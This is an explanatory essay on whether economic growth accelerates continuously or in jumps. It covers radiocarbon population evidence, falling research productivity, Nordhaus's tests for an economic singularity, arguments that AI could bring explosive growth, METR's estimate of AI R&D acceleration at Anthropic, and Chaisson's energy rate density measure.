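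These results are weak evidence for constant growth. An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 includes exponential growth, but its upper end is also close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for GWP. The old figures seem to rule out a growth rate proportional to population, but they can barely distinguish no feedback from fairly strong feedback. Garfinkel gives the regressions little weight because he considers many of the data points armchair guesses.

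### Evidence from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate how populations changed without relying on historians' guesses. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bones and other remains, whose age scientists can estimate from their radioactive carbon. Each estimate gives a range of possible years and a probability for each year. Adding up these probabilities across thousands of remains gives a curve that should rise and fall with population.

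Garfinkel relied on published population curves of this kind. Most show a short, very large surge, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or declining population. During the millennia with surges, population grew at about the rate usually estimated for 1 to 1500 CE. This pattern looks more like separate regional jumps than a slow worldwide speedup.

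Lima, Gayo and colleagues later analyzed eight regions in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024). They located the main shift in each and estimated when the rise leading up to it began. The table converts their dates to calendar years.

| Region | Rise begins | Main shift |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 10,000 BCE | 8500 BCE |
| Europe | 6300 BCE | 4400 BCE |
| East Asia | 6000 BCE | 3800 BCE |
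| South America | 5300–4900 BCE | 2600 BCE |
| West Africa | 4700 BCE | 2000 BCE |
| North America | 3200 BCE | 800 BCE |
| South Africa | 2600 BCE | 700 BCE |
| Australia | 2400 BCE | 400 BCE |

The main shifts are spread over about 8,000 years, so a single date for a worldwide farming revolution, such as Hanson's 4700 BCE, describes them poorly. Each region's rise began 1,500 to 3,000 years before its main shift, so the regional shifts were not instantaneous either.

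These curves partly support both views. Growth came in waves, from five in Australia to ten in Europe. During the transitions, the growth rate increased with population, as it did in the industrial revolution, so larger populations may have sped up growth within each jump. But some of the waves could be artifacts, because Lima and colleagues smoothed their data with a 200-year average, which can make random noise look like waves. Their method also assumed exactly one main shift per region.

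Farming may not have caused the jumps, despite the name "farming mode". *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* found that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years, and that societies adopting farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. At that rate, a population doubles in about 1,700 years, which is over a hundred times faster than growth in Hanson's hunting mode.

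If this is right, the largest jump in Hanson's series happened among foragers as well as farmers, so farming alone cannot explain it. A change in climate is another possible explanation. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* notes that the climate became warmer, wetter and much steadier around 11,700 years ago, and that both farmers and foragers then moved toward diets richer in plants. The paper finds little sign of farming's greater potential for growth until several thousand years later.

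Cemeteries provide evidence on the other side. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, studied the share of skeletons from young people, which increases with the birth rate. They found faster population growth after farming arrived, and the radiocarbon record showed the same pattern.

The two findings are compatible if farming produced a burst of growth that did not last. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that population in the central Mediterranean rose sharply when farming arrived around 6100 BCE and peaked some 600 years later. *A model of long-term population growth* describes births and deaths moving back toward balance within a few centuries of the adoption of farming. A boom followed by a slump can look like slow, steady growth when averaged over several millennia.

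Radiocarbon curves are also flawed, because old deposits decay and archaeologists dig more in some places and periods than in others. In southern Asia, for example, Lima and colleagues found many dates between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after. A change in how people live can also change how much they leave behind, which is a serious problem for studying the arrival of farming. Garfinkel put the chance that the curves are useless for this question at about one in three.

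### The replies to Garfinkel

Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Kremer's theory predicts a B of 1, but the formula reaches infinity for any B above 0. Evidence that growth did not rise in full proportion to output therefore does not rule out a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

Roodman also conceded that acceleration may be best seen as episodic. His own model, when fitted to data up to 1700, had underpredicted output in 1820. He put significant weight on the possibility that the episodes are over. But he knew of no simple equation that would produce episodes from the current state of the economy, the way the growth law produces acceleration from the economy's size.

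The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration more firmly, although he agreed that the figures for the first millennium CE are probably useless for this purpose. He showed that an error of a factor of two or so in them can remove most of the apparent acceleration. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. The usual estimates put that earlier growth at about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if the population in the year 1 was higher than estimated and only doubled by 1500, the same rate would imply about 100-fold growth over those 10,000 years, which is quite close to the estimates.

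Without this evidence, Christiano thinks we are left with our starting assumptions, which he thinks favor continuous growth. A model with three separate exponentials has many more parameters than the growth law, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and any particular version of it is less probable in advance. He also argued that regional jumps with many different causes and dates add up to something fairly smooth. He thought the radiocarbon curves looked like typical results of a continuous process with a lot of randomness.

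Garfinkel answered that we know more about history than a few growth figures. Foragers could hardly accumulate capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, through muscles or firewood, and organized research played almost no part in their growth. Christiano replied that a long list of differences explains a jump only if they all changed at once. Garfinkel thought that many of them did change within a few centuries, partly because one led to another. In the historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labor-saving machines.

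They also disagreed about China, which had about 30 times as many people as Britain but made little technological progress during Britain's industrial revolution. Garfinkel sees this as a problem for any theory in which more people produce more ideas. Christiano considers a delay of a few centuries to be ordinary noise on the scale of 12,000 years. The example shows that population is a poor guide to where growth will take off, but a theory about global growth does not have to predict where it starts.

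I think the simplicity argument is the weaker one, because the growth law also needs large random shocks to match the record, and parameter counts do not measure how much the match depends on those shocks. Several studies that allow for both continuous acceleration and jumps find some of each. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calculates that if the slow acceleration before about 1700 had continued without a break, there would be only about 0.8 billion people today. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) found hyperbolic growth for 89% of that period and transitions for the other 11%. Both used the doubtful early estimates, so they mainly show that acceleration within an era and jumps between eras can coexist.

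### What each reading implies for the future

The slowdown since the 1970s is a bigger problem for the hyperbola than for growth modes, although Hanson's preferred version of growth modes did not predict the slowdown either. If acceleration is continuous, growth should already be much faster than it is, and every further decade of ordinary growth counts against the theory. Decades of steady growth are normal if acceleration comes in jumps, and they are little help in predicting whether another jump is coming.

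Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that the choice between continuous acceleration and separate jumps matters less than it seems, because extending either pattern leads to explosive growth within a century or so. He concedes that he has no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Garfinkel also thinks that, given two past jumps, another is more likely than not, but he doesn't estimate when.

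When to expect the next jump depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years would suggest a chance of under 2% in any given century. But the industrial mode has already lasted for more doublings than the farming mode did, so by that count another jump could come at any time. Christiano prefers to count doublings because a large, fast-growing economy changes more in a year. That is reasonable if growth itself causes the next jump, but whether it does is part of what the two sides disagree about.

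Better population estimates for the farming era would help most in deciding between continuous acceleration and separate jumps. Researchers would need figures for the year 1 accurate to well within a factor of 1.5, and long regional series showing whether growth between the surges was flat or rising. Christiano thinks China's population record is the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that could be informative by itself.

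The growth of individual sectors would give earlier warning of a new growth mode than GWP would. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Once it made up 10% of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and perhaps ten a year or two later. But fast-growing sectors are common, and Hanson cautions that almost all of them slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. A sector would be good evidence of a new mode only if it kept its pace after becoming a substantial share of output.

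## Why has output growth slowed while computing has kept getting cheaper?

Output growth slowed because people began having smaller families and because each percentage point of technical progress takes more research than it used to. Cheaper computing has offset little of the slowdown, since computing is a small share of what people buy.

World population growth has slowed since its peak in 1968, and world output has grown more slowly since 1973 than in the quarter century before. But income per person in the richest countries has grown at nearly the same rate for about 150 years. The US rate of about 1.7% a year doubles income every 41 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived during those 150 years without changing the growth rate much. US output per hour worked grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947, according to the Bureau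 of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

### Smaller families

In Kremer's theory, more output feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas raise output. The demographic transition, in which a society moves from high death and birth rates to low ones, broke the link between output and population. Death rates fell first, as food, sanitation and medicine improved, while parents kept having about as many children as before. Population surged, growing fastest in the 1960s. Birth rates then fell too, because parents could expect nearly all their children to survive, schooling made each child more expensive, and higher wages increased the income parents lost by spending time raising children. Extra output now mostly raises living standards instead of adding people.

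Slower population growth explains the end of the long acceleration better than it explains the slowdown after 1973. From the 1950–1973 period to 1973–2019, population growth fell by only 0.4 percentage points, while output growth fell by 1.5. Most of the slowdown was in income per person, whose growth fell from about 2.9% to 1.9% a year. It fell partly because Europe and Japan had spent the earlier period rebuilding after the war and adopting American methods, which they could do only once.

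Smaller families also don't fully explain why growth stopped accelerating. World population has more than doubled since 1968, so there are far more potential inventors. In Kremer's equation, technology improves at a rate proportional to population, so it should now be improving more than twice as fast. It isn't, so each person must be adding less to the growth rate than before.

### More researchers for the same growth

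Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this decline directly. They started from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth that each researcher contributes. A well-known example of its decline comes from Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, or by half every ten years.

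"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. In its data on individual companies, which are less reliable, research productivity fell in more than 85% of firms, by about 10% a year on average.

Opening new fields has not kept US research productivity from falling. Engineers can invent electric motors when steam engines become harder to improve, so a decline within individual fields need not appear in figures for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues therefore compared US research effort with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital cannot explain. They measured effort as spending on research, software and other intellectual property, divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. After the 1930s, effort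 rose 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity fell somewhat, so research productivity for the whole economy fell by a factor of 41.

The US population grew less than threefold over the same period. The country kept income growing steadily by putting a rising share of its resources into research, but that share cannot increase forever.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to an earlier version of the paper, objects to the word "harder". Chips went through about 25 doublings after the early 1970s, which made them some 32 million times as dense. The reply argues that it is hardly surprising for the doubling from 32 million to 64 million to take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. By that arithmetic, each researcher now adds over a million times as many transistors to a chip as at the start.

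This is a fair point about the word, and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But the point doesn't support the case for acceleration, because if a constant percentage growth rate takes ever more researchers, a rising one takes even more.

Economists can build this decline into the theory of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a standard version:

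growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

Here A is the level of technology and I is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. For the growth rate to stay constant, the numerator and denominator must grow equally fast, so technology grows λ/φ times as fast as research effort. For the US economy, λ/φ is about 0.32.

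US research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, which implies productivity growth of 0.32 × 4.3%, or about 1.4% a year. That is realistic, but it is not independent evidence for the theory, because the 0.32 comes from much the same data. Under the theory, if research effort grew by 1% a year, about as fast as world population does now, technology would eventually improve by only about 0.3% a year.

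### Why cheaper computing adds little to measured growth

Suppose computing makes up 1% of spending and its quantity grows by 40% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Computing adds 1% × 40%, or 0.4 percentage points, to output growth. Everything else adds just under 2 points, so the economy grows by about 2.4%.

If computing keeps growing at 40% a year and stays at 1% of spending, it adds 0.4 percentage points to economic growth every year. Very fast progress in one good therefore raises the economy's growth rate once, and the rate then stays at the new level. The rate keeps rising only if the good takes up a growing share of spending or improves faster and faster. AI chips, the fastest-improving part of computing, have a share far below 1%. Buyers spent about $60 billion on them in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.2% of world output that quarter.

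The weights have to be up to date because prices change so much. In the example, the quantity of computing grows 837-fold in 20 years. If statisticians valued it at first-year prices, the economy would seem to have grown almost tenfold, and computing would make up 85% of it, even though people still spent only 1% of their money on it. A chained index avoids this by comparing each year only with the one before, using both years' prices, and multiplying the yearly changes together. By this measure, the economy grows about 1.6-fold. US statisticians adopted chained indexes for national output in the 1990s, partly because of computers.

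Chaining doesn't help when a new product replaces an old one and nobody compares the two. Nordhaus showed this in the 1990s with a history of lighting. Conventional price indexes included the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity, but left out most of the drop in the cost of light when people switched from one to the next. Nordhaus instead calculated the price of a fixed amount of light. By his estimate, conventional indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light about a thousandfold since 1800, or by 3 to 4% a year.

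Errors of this kind mean that living standards have risen more than the statistics show. They could hide an acceleration only if they have grown over time. Each good's share of spending also limits their effect, so an error of 4% a year in a good that makes up 1% of spending changes total growth by only 0.04 percentage points.

Growth is also held back because people need things besides computing, and some of those hardly improve. In a simple example, people always want equal quantities of computing and nursing care, and half of all workers start in each. Output per worker rises by 40% a year in computing but stays the same in care, so workers move from computing into care each year. Total output grows by 17% in the first year but only 1% in the eleventh, when about 97% of workers are in care. It can never more than double, however good the computers become. Economists call this drag on growth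 the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The outcome changes if people can replace nursing care with computing. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of such replacement in US data. He counts economic growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity, even if no formula becomes infinite.

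Nordhaus first looked at consumers. Growth speeds up if they respond to falling prices by spending a larger share of their money on the fast-improving goods. In data on 89 categories of consumption going back to 1929, the categories with the fastest price declines had slightly shrinking shares of spending, which lowered total consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods and services as a group took a growing share, but he found no consistent pattern among the six categories in that group.

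His other tests concern production, where substitution has larger effects. They depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms respond to relative prices. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by raising their ratio of computing to labor by more than 1%, the elasticity is above one and computing's share of their costs rises.

Over time, computing capital then does nearly all the work. Because the economy produces that capital itself, more output leads to more capital, which leads to more output. In Nordhaus's model, the growth rate eventually becomes

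g = h + s·(Y/K)·e^(ht)

Here h is the rate at which computing capital improves, s is the share of output that people save, Y/K is output per unit of capital at the start of this phase, and t is the number of years since then. The growth rate rises exponentially, so output grows double-exponentially but never reaches a singularity.

Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital improves by 10% a year, the number of workers stays constant and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, even though workers' share of income was heading toward zero. The model implies that several signs should appear as such a takeoff approaches.

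| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | About one; higher for information capital, but perhaps below one for information equipment since 2000 | Ambiguous |
| 2 | Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then a decline to 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
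| 3 | Rising share of income going to capital | A rise of almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| 4 | Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| 5 | Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, mostly in intellectual property; the share of computers and related equipment fell recently | Positive |
| 6 | Unmeasured progress in computing showing up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad speedup | Negative |

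The sixth test addresses the complaint that statisticians miss most of the progress in Silicon Valley. If a trucking company's computers improve more than the statistics show, the company delivers more goods with the same measured inputs, so the missing progress would show up as higher measured productivity in trucking. This works only for computers that businesses use. Statisticians can still miss free apps and better phones that go straight to consumers.

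Nordhaus extended the trends for the two positive tests. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Based on the fifth test, the singularity would be more than a century away.

Nordhaus's data end around 2015, before the recent boom in AI, but newer figures change his results less than one might expect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts workers' share of output in the third quarter of 2026 at 52.7%, the lowest since its series began in 1947. That leaves 47.3% for capital and other income. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2096. Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to computing, such as higher rents or profit margins, and unit profits of US nonfinancial corporations rose by almost 19% over the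 year.

The tests are better at showing that explosive growth had not begun than at predicting when it might. A straight-line projection is poorly suited to timing an accelerating process, and in Nordhaus's own simulation growth takes off only after decades. The key number, the elasticity of substitution, is also the one the data constrain least.

### How AI could restore the loop

Before the demographic transition, economic growth increased the number of workers and inventors. If AI systems could do the work of people, investment in computers would in effect add workers and inventors too. Tom Davidson made this argument at length in a 2021 report. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, where "explosive" means that world output rises by more than 30% in a year.

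The argument holds even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose an economy doubles its research effort and capital, the inputs it can increase through investment. In the formula above, doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. Doubling capital raises output by a factor of 2^β, where β measures how much of production depends on capital. If labor accounts for 70% of production, β is 0.3, and the two effects together raise output by a factor of 1.54. Because output less than doubles when these inputs double, reinvestment alone cannot sustain growth.

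If machines can do everything workers do, investment can expand the workforce as well. β is then close to 1, since a second set of factories with a second set of AI workers should produce as much as the first. Doubling everything multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. Each round of reinvestment therefore raises output by a larger percentage than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. This happens at any β above 0.68, so the argument holds even if the second set produces somewhat less than the first.

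Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that once AI can replace workers, growth could speed up without further technological progress. They estimated that in 2023 it cost about $15,000 to buy and power enough computing to match a human brain, if the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. Building AI workers at that price would produce growth of 30% a year as long as people invested at least 20% of output, an ordinary investment rate. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, 2023 prices were too high to produce that growth.

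Computing per dollar on AI chips rose about 3.5-fold between 2023 and 2026, which lowers the investment this calculation requires for the more demanding brain estimate from 100% of output to about 42%. Some East Asian countries have saved that share of their output. But the calculation leaves out robots and assumes software as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the US labor force.

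Their remaining argument covers partial automation. In their model, output requires many tasks, machines can do all but a fraction f of them at almost no cost, and people move to the tasks that are left. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds back the rest. With ρ at −1, a middling value, automating 90% of tasks raises output 100-fold, while automating half raises it only fourfold. The growth rate depends heavily on how fast automation happens. A fourfold rise over ten years would be growth of about 15% a year, but over 50 years it would be less than 3% a year, too slow to be called explosive.

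### Objections to explosive growth

The disagreement between Nordhaus and the believers in explosive growth is largely about whether AI resembles earlier machines. Nordhaus's review finds elasticities of substitution between capital and labor of around one, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Both would imply that machines cannot take over the whole economy, but these estimates come from machines that needed people to run them. Nordhaus himself gives the example of aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit altogether. Past elasticities are therefore good evidence about AI only if it leaves some essential tasks to people.

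Even a fully automated economy needs land, energy and materials, which investment may not be able to increase quickly. Nordhaus replies that technology can reduce these needs too, noting that the energy required for a calculation has fallen roughly ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC. This example is too favorable, because calculation started very far from its physical limits. Nobody can reduce the energy needed to melt a ton of steel by anything like that factor. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such inputs could matter but complain that critics rarely calculate how much growth these limits would still allow. The complaint is reasonable, because a limit that stopped output at 100 times its present level would not prevent several years of explosive growth first.

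More AI workers could also produce only more of the same things. When population doubles, output can double without anyone becoming richer, because there are twice as many people to feed. If AI workers add only to what people consume, the extra output has to be better or more varied goods for the same number of people, which is harder to achieve without new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu partly agree, but answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents of their own country would multiply output many times without any invention.

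Governments may also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think they could delay explosive growth but are unlikely to prevent it, because a country that held back would give up enormous economic and military advantages. They cite as a precedent England's ban on exporting machinery and skilled workers during the industrial revolution, which smugglers defeated and Parliament eventually repealed. The comparison is not very close, because England wanted to keep the machines for itself, whereas a government that considers AI dangerous would restrict its use at home.

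Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn against putting much confidence in this estimate because it relies on applying economic models to conditions far from any in which they have been tested. The models fit the broad outline of history, including the slowdown after population growth peaked, but economists already knew that outline when they built them.

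### Faster AI research, ordinary economic growth

If AI restores the loop, the effect should appear early in AI research, where researchers use the new systems first, and this may have begun to happen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

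Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

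Public data also point to a speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress since 2023 had sped up on three of four measures. Two straight lines fitted the data best, and the line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was two to three times as steep as the other. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so it is as hard to tell a break in the trend from continuous acceleration here as it was for computing per dollar.

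METR's rough guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but companies also use computing to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. In its model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45, so a tenfold increase in labor alone raises the pace 3.5-fold, while a tenfold increase in both raises it tenfold. After accounting for the extra computing, the paper puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

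The pattern that Bloom and colleagues found in chips seems to hold in AI research too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for models to improve twice as fast. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods also requires experiments, so researchers' own work has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the speedup has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's final guess is that doubling the rate of progress takes about a tenfold speedup. Progress can still keep accelerating if AI improves quickly enough to provide ever larger speedups, which Cotra considers a serious possibility.

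Nothing comparable has happened in the economy as a whole. US output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5% a year of 2007–2019 but almost exactly the average since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. Quarterly figures are volatile and can be heavily revised, and the preliminary estimate for that quarter was only 3.6%. Growth was also uneven over the year, with output per hour rising by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and falling by 0.1% in manufacturing.

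The two sets of figures can both be right, because a benchmark score can rise as soon as a company trains a better model, while productivity rises only after other businesses have reorganized their work around it, which took decades with electricity. Much of that work is also harder to grade than a benchmark task. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the speedup may not extend to such "messy" tasks. Even at Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

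## What does energy rate density measure, and has it risen at an accelerating rate?

Energy rate density measures how much power flows through each gram of a system, and the evidence that it has accelerated is weak. Within one kind of system, such as aircraft, it usually rises for a while and then levels off. A well-known curve of energy rate density over 14 billion years rises mainly because it moves from one kind of system to another. Energy use per person did accelerate from the Stone Age to the twentieth century, but its growth slowed in the 1970s, at about the same time as the growth of world output.

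The curve comes from the American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who argues in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014) that energy rate density tracks the complexity of everything from galaxies to jet aircraft. If he is right, technological progress continues a trend older than the Earth.

### Power divided by mass

The Sun gives off 4 × 10^26 watts and has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so its energy rate density is 0.0002 watts per kilogram. Astronomers often use ergs and grams. One watt per kilogram equals 10,000 erg per second per gram, so the Sun's value is 2 erg per second per gram. A resting person gives off about 6,000 times as much energy per gram as the Sun.

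Energy rate density differs from energy density, which is the energy stored in each kilogram or liter. Living tissue stores about 4 million joules per kilogram, and gasoline stores roughly ten times as much. But no energy flows through a closed can of gasoline, so its energy rate density is zero.

The table applies the same division to other systems. The AI computer is a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, and its power and weight are approximate.

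| System | Power | Mass | Watts per kilogram | Erg per second per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 4 × 10^26 W | 2 × 10^30 kg | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Resting adult | 81 W | 65 kg | 1.25 | 12,500 |
| Human brain | 20 W | 1.35 kg | 15 | 150,000 |
| World society | 19 trillion W | 7.3 billion people | About 50 | 500,000 |
| AI computer | 120,000 W | 1,400 kg | 86 | 860,000 |
| Average US car engine of 2004, per kilogram of car | 145,000 W | 1,600 kg | 90 | 900,000 |
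| Boeing 747-400 | 110 million W | 180,000 kg | 610 | 6 million |

The AI computer has about the same energy rate density as a twenty-year-old family car. Chaisson lists a value of 27 million for the 747, more than four times the value you get from his own figures for its power and mass.

The table shows the car and the aircraft at full power, while the adult is lying still. Chaisson warns that mixing resting and active rates makes comparisons unfair, but he ranks resting mammals below birds in flight and engines at their rated power. An accelerating cheetah reaches about 100 watts per kilogram, slightly more than the car.

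### Why Chaisson prefers energy to information

The total disorder of the universe always increases, according to the second law of thermodynamics. A star, a tree or a city stays ordered only as long as energy flows through it. Chaisson reasons that a more complex system needs a larger flow to maintain itself. He divides the flow by the system's mass because a ranking by total power would put any star above any flower.

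Other researchers gauge complexity by entropy, a measure of disorder, or by the information needed to describe a system. Chaisson (2015) objects in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* that scientists don't agree on how to define or measure either across different kinds of systems. Ranking species by genetic information also gives odd results. Humans have 3.2 billion pairs of DNA letters, while wheat has 17 billion and lungfish have 133 billion. An apple has more than twice as many genes as a person.

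*The proportion of genes in a functional category is linked to mass-specific metabolic rate and lifespan* compared 101 organisms and found that those with larger genomes tended to use less energy per gram. The correlation was weak (−0.31), but it suggests that genome size and energy rate density are not both good measures of complexity.

Power and mass are easier to measure than information, but that doesn't show that their ratio measures complexity. Chaisson partly assumes that it does, because his working definition of complexity includes the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. He once wrote that our galaxy was as complex as a tropical forest. He now considers galaxies simpler than almost any living thing, partly because their energy rate density is so low. If judgments like this one can be revised because of the measure, they cannot serve as an independent test of it.

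The power an activity takes can be a poor guide to its complexity. According to Chaisson, riding a bicycle takes about seven times as much power as fishing, which he interprets as a sign that cycling is more complex. But blood flow in an idle brain is at most 10% lower than in a busy one, which suggests that hard thinking takes little extra power. By Chaisson's reasoning, proving a theorem would be hardly more complex than daydreaming.

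### Chaisson's values and dates

The table below gives Chaisson's main values, each with the date when that kind of system appeared.

| System | Appeared | Erg per second per gram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 billion years ago | 0.01, rising to 0.1 |
| Sun | 5 billion years ago | 1 at first, 2 now, 100 as a future red giant |
| Protists (single-celled organisms such as algae) | 470 million years ago | 1,000 |
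| Conifers and their relatives | 350 million years ago | 5,000 |
| Flowering plants | 125 million years ago | 7,000 |
| Maize, sugarcane and similar plants | 30 million years ago | 20,000 |
| Fish and amphibians | 500–370 million years ago | 4,000 |
| Reptiles | 320 million years ago | 3,000 |
| Mammals | 200 million years ago | 40,000 |
| Birds in flight | 125 million years ago | 90,000 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 years ago | 40,000 |
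| Farming societies | 10,000 years ago | 100,000 |
| Industrial societies | 200 years ago | 300,000 |
| World society | Today | 500,000 |
| The most energy-intensive countries | Today | 2 million |
| Jet aircraft | Today | 10 million or more |

Chaisson's papers don't always give the same ranges. The 2015 paper has the Milky Way rising from 0.001 to 10, which is a hundred times the value in the table. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, gives society and machines the same range as plants and animals, 1,000 to 100,000. This must be a misprint, because most of the societies and machines in that paper are above that range.

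Chaisson calls the overall rise exponential, but on a logarithmic vertical axis his curve bends upward from physical to biological to cultural evolution, which means the growth is faster than exponential. Some of the values seem to support this. Energy rate density doubled about every 500 million years from the Sun to the protists, every 53 million years from the protists to the birds, and every 4,300 years from the first farmers to today's world society.

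Other pairs of points give very different results. Energy rate density rose by about a tenth in the 125 million years between the first birds and the first farmers, and it did not rise at all between the first mammals and the hunter-gatherers.

### The choice of systems

Most of the rise comes from comparing different kinds of systems. A protist's energy rate density is 500 times the Sun's, but that difference is not a change in stars, which still shine about as they did before. Within the plants, the values in the table span a factor of 20, and within the animals a factor of 30.

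A different choice of star would remove much of the early rise. Chaisson gives most stars values between 2 and 1,000 erg per second per gram, and the Sun is near the bottom of that range. But a star with 100 times the Sun's mass shines about a million times as brightly, so its energy rate density is about 20,000 erg per second per gram, the same as his figure for a person going about an ordinary day. Such stars existed billions of years before the Sun.

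Chaisson answers that the curve follows the path that led to humans, through our own galaxy, star and planet. That justifies including the Sun, but not birds or maize, which are not our ancestors. A curve restricted to our own ancestry would also provide little evidence about whether complexity in general has accelerated.

The dates are another weakness, because Chaisson takes metabolic rates measured in living animals and places each group's value at the time the group first appeared. A modern trout has been evolving for as long as a modern sparrow, so its metabolism is only indirect evidence about fish 500 million years ago. His summary of the animals also leaves out invertebrates, which make up more than 95% of animal species. They came before fish, yet he puts their average at 10,000, over twice the value for fish.

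Chaisson says that single kinds of system tend to follow S-curves, and that the overall curve is probably the sum of many of these. His values for aircraft, for example, rise from 1 million for the Wright brothers' engine of 1903 to 7.5 million for the Liberty engine of the First World War, 23 million for the Boeing 707 of 1959 and 27 million for the 747-400, which entered service in 1989. The doubling time between successive values lengthened from about five years to 26 and then to 130. The early values appear to be for the engine alone and the later ones for the whole aircraft, so part of the slowdown may come from this change in what was measured.

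Cars show steadier growth. The power per kilogram of US passenger cars rose by 1.0% a year from 1978 to 1988, 2.2% a year in the following decade and 1.3% a year from 1998 to 2004. Chaisson sees signs of leveling off in engines, aircraft and perhaps society as a whole.

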